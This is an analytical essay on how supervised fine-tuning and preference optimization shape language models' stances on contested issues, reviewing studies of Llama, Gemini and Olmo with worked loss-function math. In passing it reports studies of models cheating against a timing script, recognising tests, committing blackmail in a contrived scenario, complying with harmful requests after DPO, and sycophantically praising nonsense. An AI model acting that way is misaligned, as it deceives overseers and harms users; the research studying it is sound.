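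OpenAI's training method makes this plausible. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) first applied SFT to a model from the GPT-3.5 series, using conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. It then ran several rounds of PPO based on trainers' rankings of the model's answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which generated most of the WildChat answers, belongs to the same series, though WildChat's users talked to later versions than the one OpenAI described.

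The model that generated Alpaca's answers, text-davinci-003, had similar training. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a post by Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, describes it as trained with PPO. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had gone through only SFT, on human demonstrations and highly rated model samples. Alpaca would have contained no answers from a PPO-trained model if Taori and colleagues had used text-davinci-002 instead.

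OpenAI also asked for neutrality explicitly. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) explains that human reviewers rated possible outputs according to written guidelines, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Kopytoff (2023) reported in *Fortune* that, under the guidelines, a chatbot asked about a subject like racism was supposed to present other people's viewpoints without judging any group as good or bad. Many rounds of rating under an instruction like that would probably produce the kind of answers that are common in WildChat.

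It is still an inference that ChatGPT's neutrality came from OpenAI's preference training. The trainers who wrote its example conversations may have followed similar guidance, in which case OpenAI's SFT could have produced the neutrality. OpenAI has not published the stance measurements from intermediate checkpoints that would settle this. If the preference ratings were responsible, then preference optimization set ChatGPT's stance, and SFT set Llama 3's by copying it.

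OpenAI trained both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT with PPO on human ratings, but the datasets they produced, Alpaca and WildChat respectively, have very different stance profiles. So preference training doesn't automatically make a model neutral. The difference could come from what the raters rewarded, or from the prompts, since WildChat's users often asked for an opinion and Alpaca's prompts were mostly tasks.

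Separating the effect of the prompts from the effect of the model that wrote the answers (the teacher) requires giving several teachers the same questions. *Imprinting* (2026) does this for safety behavior. Its teachers include an ordinary model, a version that accepts harmful requests and a version that avoids them. All of them answered questions from a pool of 16,364 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the researchers kept only questions that every teacher answered correctly at least once. Each student model then trained on one teacher's correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so a student could pick up its teacher's attitude to harm only through ordinary technical answers. The paper reports that this kind of training can shift a student's behavior.

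The same design would work for stances. One teacher could favor immigration and another oppose it, and both could answer the questions in WildChat. If students trained only on the answers about cooking and programming still diverged on immigration, checking an SFT dataset for political content would not be enough to rule out an effect on stances.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Llama-3-3B is a small model, and a single round of SFT on Alpaca is very different from how leading companies train their products. Google DeepMind's comparison of SFT-only and released versions of Gemini is useful because it used a production pipeline. Google trained the SFT-only models on Gemini's own SFT data, while the released versions also went through reinforcement learning and any other steps Google takes after SFT.

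Google DeepMind ran several kinds of test:

- dilemmas in a single prompt, adapted from the auditing tool Petri, in which another model judged whether Gemini made the wrong decision and whether it realized that it was being tested
- harmless requests that look harmful, to see how often the model refused them, and harmful requests, to see how often it complied
- a programming task in which the model had to make an algorithm faster and could cheat against the script that timed it
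- 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with automated checks for a list of unwanted behaviors

The two sets of models scored more similarly on these tests than Google DeepMind had expected. For instance, one might have expected a model to learn to cheat on a timing script during reinforcement learning, when it is rewarded for fast code.

Bhatia and colleagues cite the result as a sign that their finding extends from values to safety in general. That goes further than the evidence, since the researchers who reported the result caution that it may not hold even for future versions of Gemini, let alone for other model families. A company that put more effort into safety during reinforcement learning might see a much larger difference between the two models. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety training at that stage might be ineffective.

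The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT. It shows that the later stages changed little on these tests, but measuring how much SFT changed would require scores for the pretrained models. If the pretrained Gemini already had most of these tendencies, SFT might have done little more than make them visible in an assistant's answers. Bhatia and colleagues can better isolate the effect of SFT because they measured stances before and after it and trained the same base model on two datasets.

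In its follow-up work, Google DeepMind traces some of Gemini's traits to the teacher model that generated its SFT answers, and notes that developers could instill a behavior in a teacher by reinforcement learning and then pass it on more easily. The next model would then learn through SFT a behavior that came from reinforcement learning, and a test that removes only the latest round of reinforcement learning would miss that earlier influence.

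### Why deleting examples often fails

Google DeepMind studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini to find out why deleting the SFT examples that display a trait so often fails to remove it. The traits were negative emotion after a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong, date confusion (doubting that the year was really 2026), and willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. The sources were Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Chinese models (Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1), and Olmo's original data, whose answers came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

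Date confusion and blackmail persisted after fine-tuning on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after fine-tuning on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts. The pretrained model was also the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. Students tended to score higher on a trait when their teacher did, but they were less confused about dates than their teachers and more prone to blackmail.

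This is the clearest evidence that SFT can pass on a teacher's traits, though the traits involved are easier to define than a stance on immigration. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers changed the prompts, but the choice of teacher made no significant difference. So a trait can depend more on the questions in an SFT dataset than on which teacher answered them.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. They tried replacing the answers to just these prompts, and also tried removing the prompts altogether:

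| The 734 date-related prompts | The other prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Almost as if nothing had been removed |

The results for blackmail were similar, with 540 prompts whose answers involved role-play. Replacing a small set of answers could add or remove each trait, but deleting them had almost no effect.

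A likely reason is that the model has no training examples for the deleted prompts, so it generalizes from the remaining data. Google DeepMind suggests that milder examples of the trait may escape the filter and be enough to teach it. Another possibility is that the model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would have written them, then behaves like that assistant in situations the data no longer cover. The experiments did not determine which explanation is correct, but they showed that using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts about potentially harmful requests, less than 1 percent of the total, was enough to increase blackmail.

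None of this work tested contested social issues, but the lesson probably applies to a dataset like WildChat. Suppose a developer deletes every WildChat refusal about abortion so that the model will explain both sides of the debate. Thousands of refusals on other sensitive subjects would remain, along with every disclaimer about having no opinions, and the model could easily extend them to abortion. Google DeepMind's results suggest keeping the abortion prompts and writing new answers to them.

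## What preference optimization does with ordinary preference data

Chat assistants leaned further left than base models, and human feedback was the best-known difference between the two. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 therefore had good reason to suspect that preference training gave assistants their opinions. But the assistants had also undergone SFT, and companies rarely released the intermediate model needed to separate the two effects.

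### The early case for preference training

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compares nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. Its similarity score is 1 if a model's probabilities for the answer options match the distribution of a group's answers exactly, and 0 if the two distributions are as far apart as the answer scale allows. The table gives the scores of three OpenAI models and the kind of post-training each one had.

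| Model | Post-training | Similarity to conservatives | Similarity to liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.038 |

Text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well than davinci did, but the decline was smaller for liberals. Its answers were also far more uniform than those of real people. It typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99, and its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99 percent. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had already reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that models trained on human feedback often took left-leaning and pro-environmental positions.

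The raters' opinions seemed a natural explanation. OpenAI's later models best matched groups that were liberal, well educated and well paid. These groups resembled the workers described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young, often had college degrees and included almost nobody over 65. If raters preferred answers they agreed with, a reward model would learn their opinions and PPO would train the language model to express them.

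Comparing finished models could not test this explanation. The category "human feedback-tuned" in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* covered both supervised and reinforcement learning, and the companies' descriptions were so incomplete that some supposed base models might also have had instruction training. In the table, text-davinci-002 already shows half of the later model's lean, which hints that SFT mattered. But the models may have differed in other ways, and OpenAI's SFT data included model answers that raters had scored highly, so raters' opinions could have entered at either stage.

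### Further training on two public datasets

Bhatia and colleagues took SFT models they had trained themselves and trained them further on two popular preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, several models answer each prompt, and the preference pairs are based on ratings of the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. HH-RLHF contains pairs of answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used 60,908 pairs from each dataset and made three passes over them with each of PPO, DPO and SimPO, starting each time from the same SFT model. With 32 pairs per batch, this took about 5,700 steps for DPO and SimPO.

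The published drift magnitudes for UltraFeedback cover three topics and appear to be for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, the model in the accompanying graphs.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
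| Immigration | DPO | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | 0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | PPO | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | DPO | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Climate change | SimPO | 0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as "minimal to no value drift". That description fits the abortion results reasonably well. With 50 questions per topic, a change of 0.05 could easily be noise, and even a change of 0.13 would leave a model that started at 0.86 or more neutral in most of its answers.

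It doesn't fit climate change. The SFT model's support for climate action was at least 0.40, and it can't have been above 0.56, because DPO on data that favored climate action later raised it by 0.44. SimPO on UltraFeedback would therefore have raised it to between 0.67 and 0.83. Support went from roughly half of the model's answers to roughly three quarters, even though nobody had designed the dataset to promote climate action.

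The results for immigration are in between. SFT on WildChat had raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. SimPO reversed 0.17 of that, nearly half, and PPO reversed about a quarter. SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration by 0.15, which Bhatia and colleagues present as an example of SFT shaping a model's values, while SimPO on UltraFeedback raised it by 0.18. The starting models were different, so these figures don't cleanly compare the two stages, but it's hard to say that the first change shaped the model's values and the second was negligible.

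The neutral probability fell in all nine rows, by 0.13 on average, whereas noise alone should have produced some rises. The rows are not independent, because all three methods share one starting score per topic, and an unusually high starting score would make all three methods appear to lower the probability. But the starting scores would have to be unusually high on all three topics to explain the result. It is more likely that UltraFeedback made the model somewhat more inclined to take a side.

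The direction of the model's shift depended on the method. Under PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost neutrality became support. Under DPO, most of it became opposition on immigration and climate change, and on abortion it split about evenly. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO caused slightly more change than the others. That is arguably true of abortion, but SimPO caused the most change on the other two topics. They also gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as that of PPO or SimPO, following common settings for each, so the table can't show which method would change stances most at equal strength.

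Most of the changes came early. Of the 27 published drift times, 22 are 0.28 or lower, within the first of the three passes through the data.

The published evidence for HH-RLHF is a graph of stance probabilities on abortion, which stay roughly level. With UltraFeedback, PPO and SimPO also moved the model less on abortion than on any other topic, so the graph is weak evidence of how HH-RLHF would affect answers on climate. The authors report the same stability across all the topics they examined.

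### Pairs that take the same side

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the stability to a small value gap. For each preference pair related to a topic, they take the Euclidean distance between the judge's stance probabilities for the two answers:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \big(p(s \mid x, y_w, T) - p(s \mid x, y_l, T)\big)^2}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the sum runs over the three stances. If the chosen answer scores 0.80 for support, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for oppose, and the rejected one scores 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the gap is 0.07. If the scores are instead (0.90, 0.10, 0) for the chosen answer and (0, 0.10, 0.90) for the rejected one, the gap is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41.

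In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap. The two answers usually took much the same position and differed in length, tone or writing style. If a few pairs do have a wide gap, the histogram of distances can't show whether the chosen answers in them mostly support or mostly oppose the topic, which greatly affects what a model learns from them.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

The loss that DPO minimizes shows why a pair with no value gap should have little effect on stance. For a single pair it is

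$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, the term $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, minus that of the rejected one, $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The term $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference for the frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The margin $m$ measures how much more the model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Bhatia and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

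The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the frozen reference model contributes nothing, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction of the step, toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the factor in front sets its size. At the start the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5. When $m$ reaches 20, which for two 200-token answers is an average shift of only 0.05 per token, the factor has fallen to about 0.12, so the pair has less than a quarter of its original weight in the update.

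SFT on the chosen answer would use only the first term in the bracket, which would make everything about that answer more likely, including its stance. DPO also subtracts the second term, so whatever the two answers have in common tends to cancel out.

A toy model makes the cancellation exact. Suppose an answer consists of nothing but a stance and a style, and the model picks them independently, with separate parameters for each:

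$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_\theta(\text{stance}) + \log q_\theta(\text{style})$$

Both answers in a pair support immigration. The chosen one has headings, and the rejected one is a single block of text. The bracket becomes

$$\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{support}) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{support})\big] + \big[\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(\text{headings}) - \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(\text{block})\big]$$

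and the stance part is zero. A million such pairs would teach the model to use headings and leave its position on immigration exactly where it was.

Real datasets contain some pairs that disagree. Take 100 pairs, of which 90 share a stance, 6 favor support over opposition and 4 favor opposition over support, and assume that the 10 disagreeing pairs match in style. Let $d$ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of support, $\log(p(\text{support})/p(\text{oppose}))$. The part of the total loss that depends on stance is

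$$-6\log\sigma(\beta d) - 4\log\sigma(-\beta d)$$

At $d = 0$, the slope of the loss is $-\beta(6-4)/2$, or $-\beta$. If all 100 pairs had favored support, it would have been $-50\beta$, so the slope for the mixed dataset starts out one fiftieth as steep. If a training run on the unanimous dataset were just long enough to raise support from 0.50 to 0.88, a run of the same length on the mixed dataset would raise it to about 0.51, a change too small to detect with 50 questions.

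But the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta d) = 0.6$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that means $d \approx 4.05$. This would multiply the odds of support by 58, raising a model's probability of support from 0.50 to 0.98. The 90 agreeing pairs take up training steps but don't hold the stance in place, so a majority of 6 to 4 among the rest is enough to bring the model close to full support, given enough training. A small value gap is therefore a reason to expect slow drift, but it doesn't guarantee that the stance will hold. Training on UltraFeedback for 20 passes instead of 3 would be a useful check.

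### What the toy model leaves out

In a real language model, the same parameters produce both stance and style. An update that makes answers longer or warmer can therefore also change which side they take, even if both answers in every training pair take the same position. The log-probabilities also don't separate neatly into stance and style, because some styles go with some positions. For example, a cautious, hedged tone fits a neutral answer better than a partisan one.

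Refusals are probably the most important case. Suppose the chosen answer to a question about immigration sets out both sides, and the rejected one is "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". The judge should label both as neutral, so the value gap is close to zero. DPO will still make the disclaimer less likely. In the invented example from the discussion of SFT, a model began 60 percent of its immigration answers with a disclaimer and was neutral 73 percent of the time. If preference training cut disclaimers to 40 percent and changed nothing else, the neutral probability would be

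$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.62$$

That is a fall of 0.11, similar to the falls on immigration under PPO and DPO. UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness and instruction-following would tend to penalize refusals, so this is a plausible reason for the loss of neutrality in all nine rows. Bhatia and colleagues' stance scores can't confirm it because they don't separate refusals from balanced answers.

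PPO can also change a model's stances through its reward model. The reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, with a loss of the same form, so pairs whose two answers take the same stance on immigration don't teach it to score one side higher. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that a reward model can also inherit value biases from its base model. If the reward model already favors answers that support climate action, PPO will reward them whether or not the preference data did. This could explain why PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20, while DPO raised it by 0.01 with the same pairs and no reward model. It can't explain the result for SimPO, which raised support even more without a reward model. SimPO also has no reference model to keep it near its starting point, which may have mattered more.

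### Audits of other preference datasets

Independent audits support the claim that ordinary preference pairs differ mostly in style. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, which break a complex numerical representation into simpler features that people can label. They examine which preferences a dataset can measure and, separately, which preferences its annotators express. For example, if both answers in every pair support immigration, an annotator who opposes it can't show that by choosing between them.

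*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that a small number of interpretable features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier workshop paper on the same approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets. Its example of a concept is a multi-paragraph response with headers, and a preference for that format does not express a position on a contested issue such as abortion.

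Movva and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37 percent without reducing general performance. A dislike of refusals is in one sense a style preference, but it could move a model off a neutral stance.

The lack of disagreement seems to begin with the models that write the answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of current models. The researchers argue that existing datasets can't capture this variety because the candidate answers are too alike. Recruiting a more politically diverse group of annotators would then achieve little unless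 they were first given answers that disagree, which could be generated by asking one model for several deliberately different replies.

### Olmo 3's values moved during DPO

The strongest evidence that ordinary preference data can change a model's values comes from Olmo 3. Sun and colleagues ranked the values of its 7-billion-parameter instruct model after each stage of training. The ranking changed markedly during SFT on instructions and again during DPO. It changed much less during the final reinforcement learning stage, possibly because that stage rewarded only answers a program could check.

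SFT, which included examples written to teach safe behavior, had raised the priority the model gave to safety-related values. DPO also partly reversed that increase, and the final model gave those values fairly low priority. The preference data was ordinary, since Olmo's developers had assembled it to make a better general assistant.

The researchers predicted much of the change from the preference data before training on it. They ran each preference pair through the SFT model and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. For each value, they also used example answers that favored or opposed it to find a direction in the same numerical space. The dot product of a pair's difference and a value's direction measures how far the pair points toward that value, and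 the average over the dataset gives the predicted change. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that they ranked the values identically.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less impressive than it looks. Most of the change came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, and the prediction method was probably detecting that shift. Since many values also changed together on the queries built without refusals, refusal may be the most visible part of a broader tendency toward caution.

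If so, the Olmo result conflicts less with the findings of Bhatia and colleagues than it appears to. A model that refuses less will rank lower on cautious values. Its neutral score on V-PRISM will also drop, as happened with UltraFeedback on all three topics. Preference training makes models more willing to answer, and both studies could be measuring that general effect, though one reports it as a marked change in values and the other as a minor fluctuation in stance. Neither establishes that ordinary preference data gives a model a new position on abortion, and the Olmo study didn't measure positions.

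Preference training barely changed other traits of Olmo 3. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles, found no systematic variation in risk attitudes attributable to DPO or the final reinforcement learning.

A further experiment on Olmo complicates the value-gap account. The researchers applied DPO to the SFT model with the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written before this training, and the training made answers like them more likely. The toy model can't reproduce this because it can't represent a chosen answer that is better than the rejected one but worse than the model's own. The same could happen with stances. A model that normally stays neutral on immigration might start to take sides if both answers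 in every pair did so, even if the chosen answer was always the milder one.

### Tracing a change to particular pairs

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, shows that a minority of preference pairs can cause a clear change in behavior. During DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version of the older Olmo 2 learned to comply with certain harmful requests that the SFT model had refused, but only when the request included an instruction about format, such as a word limit.

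The researchers used 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently. For each, they took the SFT model's activations for the compliant answer minus those for the refusal, then averaged the results into a single vector. They compared this vector with the chosen-minus-rejected difference for each of the 378,000 pairs in the DPO dataset. In the pairs that matched best, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They then altered the dataset and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint:

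| Change to the preference data | Reduction in the harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Removing the 30,000 best-matching pairs | 63% |
| Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Removing all answers by 4 of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs are about 8 percent of the dataset. In other pairs the chosen answer was instead a refusal, but these didn't prevent the change. This resembles the toy model, where most pairs are irrelevant to the trait and a lopsided minority determines which way it moves. An audit that reported only the typical gap between chosen and rejected answers would have found nothing alarming.

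Removing data worked far better here than it usually does with SFT. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee filtered Olmo's SFT data to try to remove traits including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides of contested issues. Filtering had little effect on either. The form of the DPO loss may explain some of the contrast. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so deleting a pair removes the effect of that difference. An SFT example reinforces everything about its answer, so a lean can persist in thousands of examples that no filter would flag. But the contrast could be due just as much to Goodfire targeting a narrow behavior while Rosser and Lee targeted broad ones.

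Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* extends the approach to Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. Before training, the company predicted which behaviors DPO would strengthen or weaken, and its predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in what models learned (R² = 0.9). DPO on Dolci improved general performance but also made models substantially more likely to comply with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. Ai2 (2026), which built Olmo, says the method traced part of this increase to pairs whose chosen answer encouraged compliance.

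Some of the changes were so narrow that an ordinary test would have missed them. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make models more sycophantic, but found almost no change in its general tests. However, after DPO the model lavishly praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, whereas before it had responded neutrally. Stances could shift just as narrowly. If preference training changed a model's answers about asylum but not about work visas, the average over 50 immigration questions would shift only slightly, and a researcher might reasonably attribute that to noise. Scoring groups of related questions separately would make such a shift easier to find, though each group would need many more questions than V-PRISM has.

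## What preference optimization does when the preferred answers take sides

In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, both answers take much the same stance, so training on them can't show what preference optimization does when the answers disagree. Bhatia and colleagues therefore generated pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it.

### One set of pairs, labeled both ways

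The researchers took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, all on the 11 V-PRISM topics. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a Chinese model chosen because it seldom refused, answer each prompt twice. For one answer, they told it to strongly support a value, such as support for immigration, and to reflect that stance in every response, even a factual one. For the other, they told it to strongly oppose the value. They read 100 random pairs and found that the answers followed the instructions.

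Many of the prompts don't ask for an opinion. For example, one asks how gender roles have changed in the last 50 years, and both answers start with men as breadwinners and women as caretakers. The supporting answer then covers paternity leave and the LGBTQ+ rights movement, while the opposing answer turns to people who think traditional roles keep society stable. Since one model wrote both answers, they probably differ less in style than the answers in an ordinary preference pair.

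Bhatia and colleagues trained models on these pairs under two conditions. In the support condition they marked every supporting answer as chosen, and in the oppose condition they swapped the labels. Both conditions used the same prompts and answers, so apart from random variation, any difference between the models must come from the labels. Three passes over the data took about 886 steps, less than a sixth of the number in the UltraFeedback runs.

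The table shows how far each method raised the stance of the chosen answers in Llama-3-3B, starting from the model after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, support | DPO, oppose | SimPO, support | SimPO, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Climate change | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
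| Economic and social policy | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | −0.01 |

The DPO results show that preference optimization can change a model's stances. They are also strong evidence that the value gap matters, since DPO on UltraFeedback raised support by only 0.07 on abortion, 0.02 on immigration and 0.01 on climate change in a run more than six times as long.

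PPO and SimPO don't show the same contrast. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback but by 0.05 on pairs that consistently favored it. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 on UltraFeedback and by 0.15 on the one-sided pairs. The longer runs on UltraFeedback may explain these results, but a wide value gap was neither necessary nor sufficient for these two methods to move a stance.

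The labels did affect SimPO. Support for immigration rose by 0.15 in the support condition and fell by 0.06 in the oppose condition. But neutral answers replaced the lost support, and SimPO didn't raise opposition by more than 0.04 on any of the 11 topics.

### Filling a neutral default

The large changes on abortion started from a model that rarely took a side. Its probability of giving a neutral answer was at least 0.86, and the other published changes imply that its probability of support was at most about 0.11 and of opposition at most about 0.09. DPO made this model take whichever side the labels favored, but that does not show that DPO can make a model that consistently supports abortion rights oppose them.

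Climate change is a better test of reversal. After SFT on WildChat, the probability of support for climate action was between 0.40 and 0.56. DPO in the oppose condition cut support by 0.40 and raised opposition by 0.57, so the model ended with opposition at 0.60 or more and support at 0.16 or less. On gender and LGBTQ+ identity, support fell by 0.34 and opposition rose by 0.61. DPO can therefore overturn a lean, though on both topics the model also gave many neutral answers before DPO.

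It may seem odd that neutral answers almost vanished on abortion, since the pairs were meant to contain none and so gave DPO no neutral answers to reject. A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has a score for each stance, and the probability of a stance is proportional to the exponential of its score. A pair that prefers support to opposition pushes the support score up and the opposition score down, and does nothing to the neutral score. Start with probabilities of 0.07 for support, 0.88 for neutral and 0.05 for opposition. If training raises the support score by 5 and lowers the opposition score by 5, then

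$$p(\text{support}) = \frac{0.07\,e^{5}}{0.07\,e^{5} + 0.88 + 0.05\,e^{-5}} \approx 0.92$$

and the neutral probability falls to about 0.08. The neutral answers lose only because support has become so much more likely.

A model can keep the wording of a neutral answer while taking a side. In a published example, the SimPO model from the support condition still opens its answer on abortion with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs", then argues for access to safe abortion without discrimination. The disclaimer came from SFT on WildChat, and training on the synthetic pairs probably did little to discourage it. An auditor who counted disclaimers would wrongly classify this answer as neutral.

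### Topics on which the labels misfire

Some topics gave counterintuitive results. For example, DPO in the oppose condition raised opposition to "family and relationship values" by 0.20 but also raised support by 0.18. This is probably because the judge's label for the topic is vague. The opposing answers defended traditional families, which could also count as support for "family and relationship values".

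The results for racism are stranger, because DPO moved the model's measured stance away from the answers it rewarded. Measured support for racism rose by 0.18 in the oppose condition, which rewarded answers that opposed racism, and fell by 0.07 in the support condition, which rewarded answers in favor of it.

The topics may have interfered with one another, because Bhatia and colleagues trained on all of them together. The preferred answers in the support condition favored immigration, LGBTQ+ rights and progressive economics alongside racism. A model that learned a broadly progressive outlook from most of this data might apply it to racism too, and so oppose it. The oppose condition would have the reverse effect. The judge may also have misread the answers, since it is unclear what "supports the topic of racism" means for anything except open bigotry. Training on one topic at a time would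 distinguish between these explanations.

### What PPO is trying to reach

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for departing from the reference model. The PPO objective makes it possible to check how strong that restraint should be. For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

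The first term is the average reward $r$ of the model's answers. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

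where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference model:

$$J(\theta) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Under this optimal model, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

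Suppose that the reference model supports immigration in 95 percent of its answers and opposes it in 5 percent, and that every opposing answer has a reward higher by $d$ than every supporting one. At the optimum, the odds of opposition are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{oppose})}{\pi^*(\text{support})} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\,e^{d/\beta}$$

If the initial lean is 95 to 5, the two stances become equally likely when $e^{d/\beta} = 19$, which requires $d = \beta \ln 19 \approx 2.94\beta$.

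Bhatia and colleagues set PPO's $\beta$ to 0.05, so the optimal model splits evenly when opposing answers have a reward advantage of about 0.15. In the standard formula for reward models, the probability that one answer beats another is $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in their rewards, and $\sigma(0.15)$ is about 0.54. The reward model would therefore need to predict only a 54 percent preference for opposing answers.

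In the oppose condition, the answer opposing immigration was the preferred one in every pair. A reward model that had learned this even moderately well might score that answer 2 points higher than the alternative, which corresponds to an 88 percent probability of being preferred. That difference would multiply the odds of opposition by $e^{40}$, and the optimal model would oppose immigration in practically every answer, but the actual PPO model raised opposition by 0.08.

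So the penalty can't be the whole explanation unless the reward model barely distinguished the two sides. Bhatia and colleagues did find that drift decreased as $\beta$ increased, so the penalty has some effect. But PPO appears to have stopped well short of the balance between reward and penalty. The reward model's scores for supporting and opposing answers would show how far short it stopped.

### PPO after SFT on Alpaca

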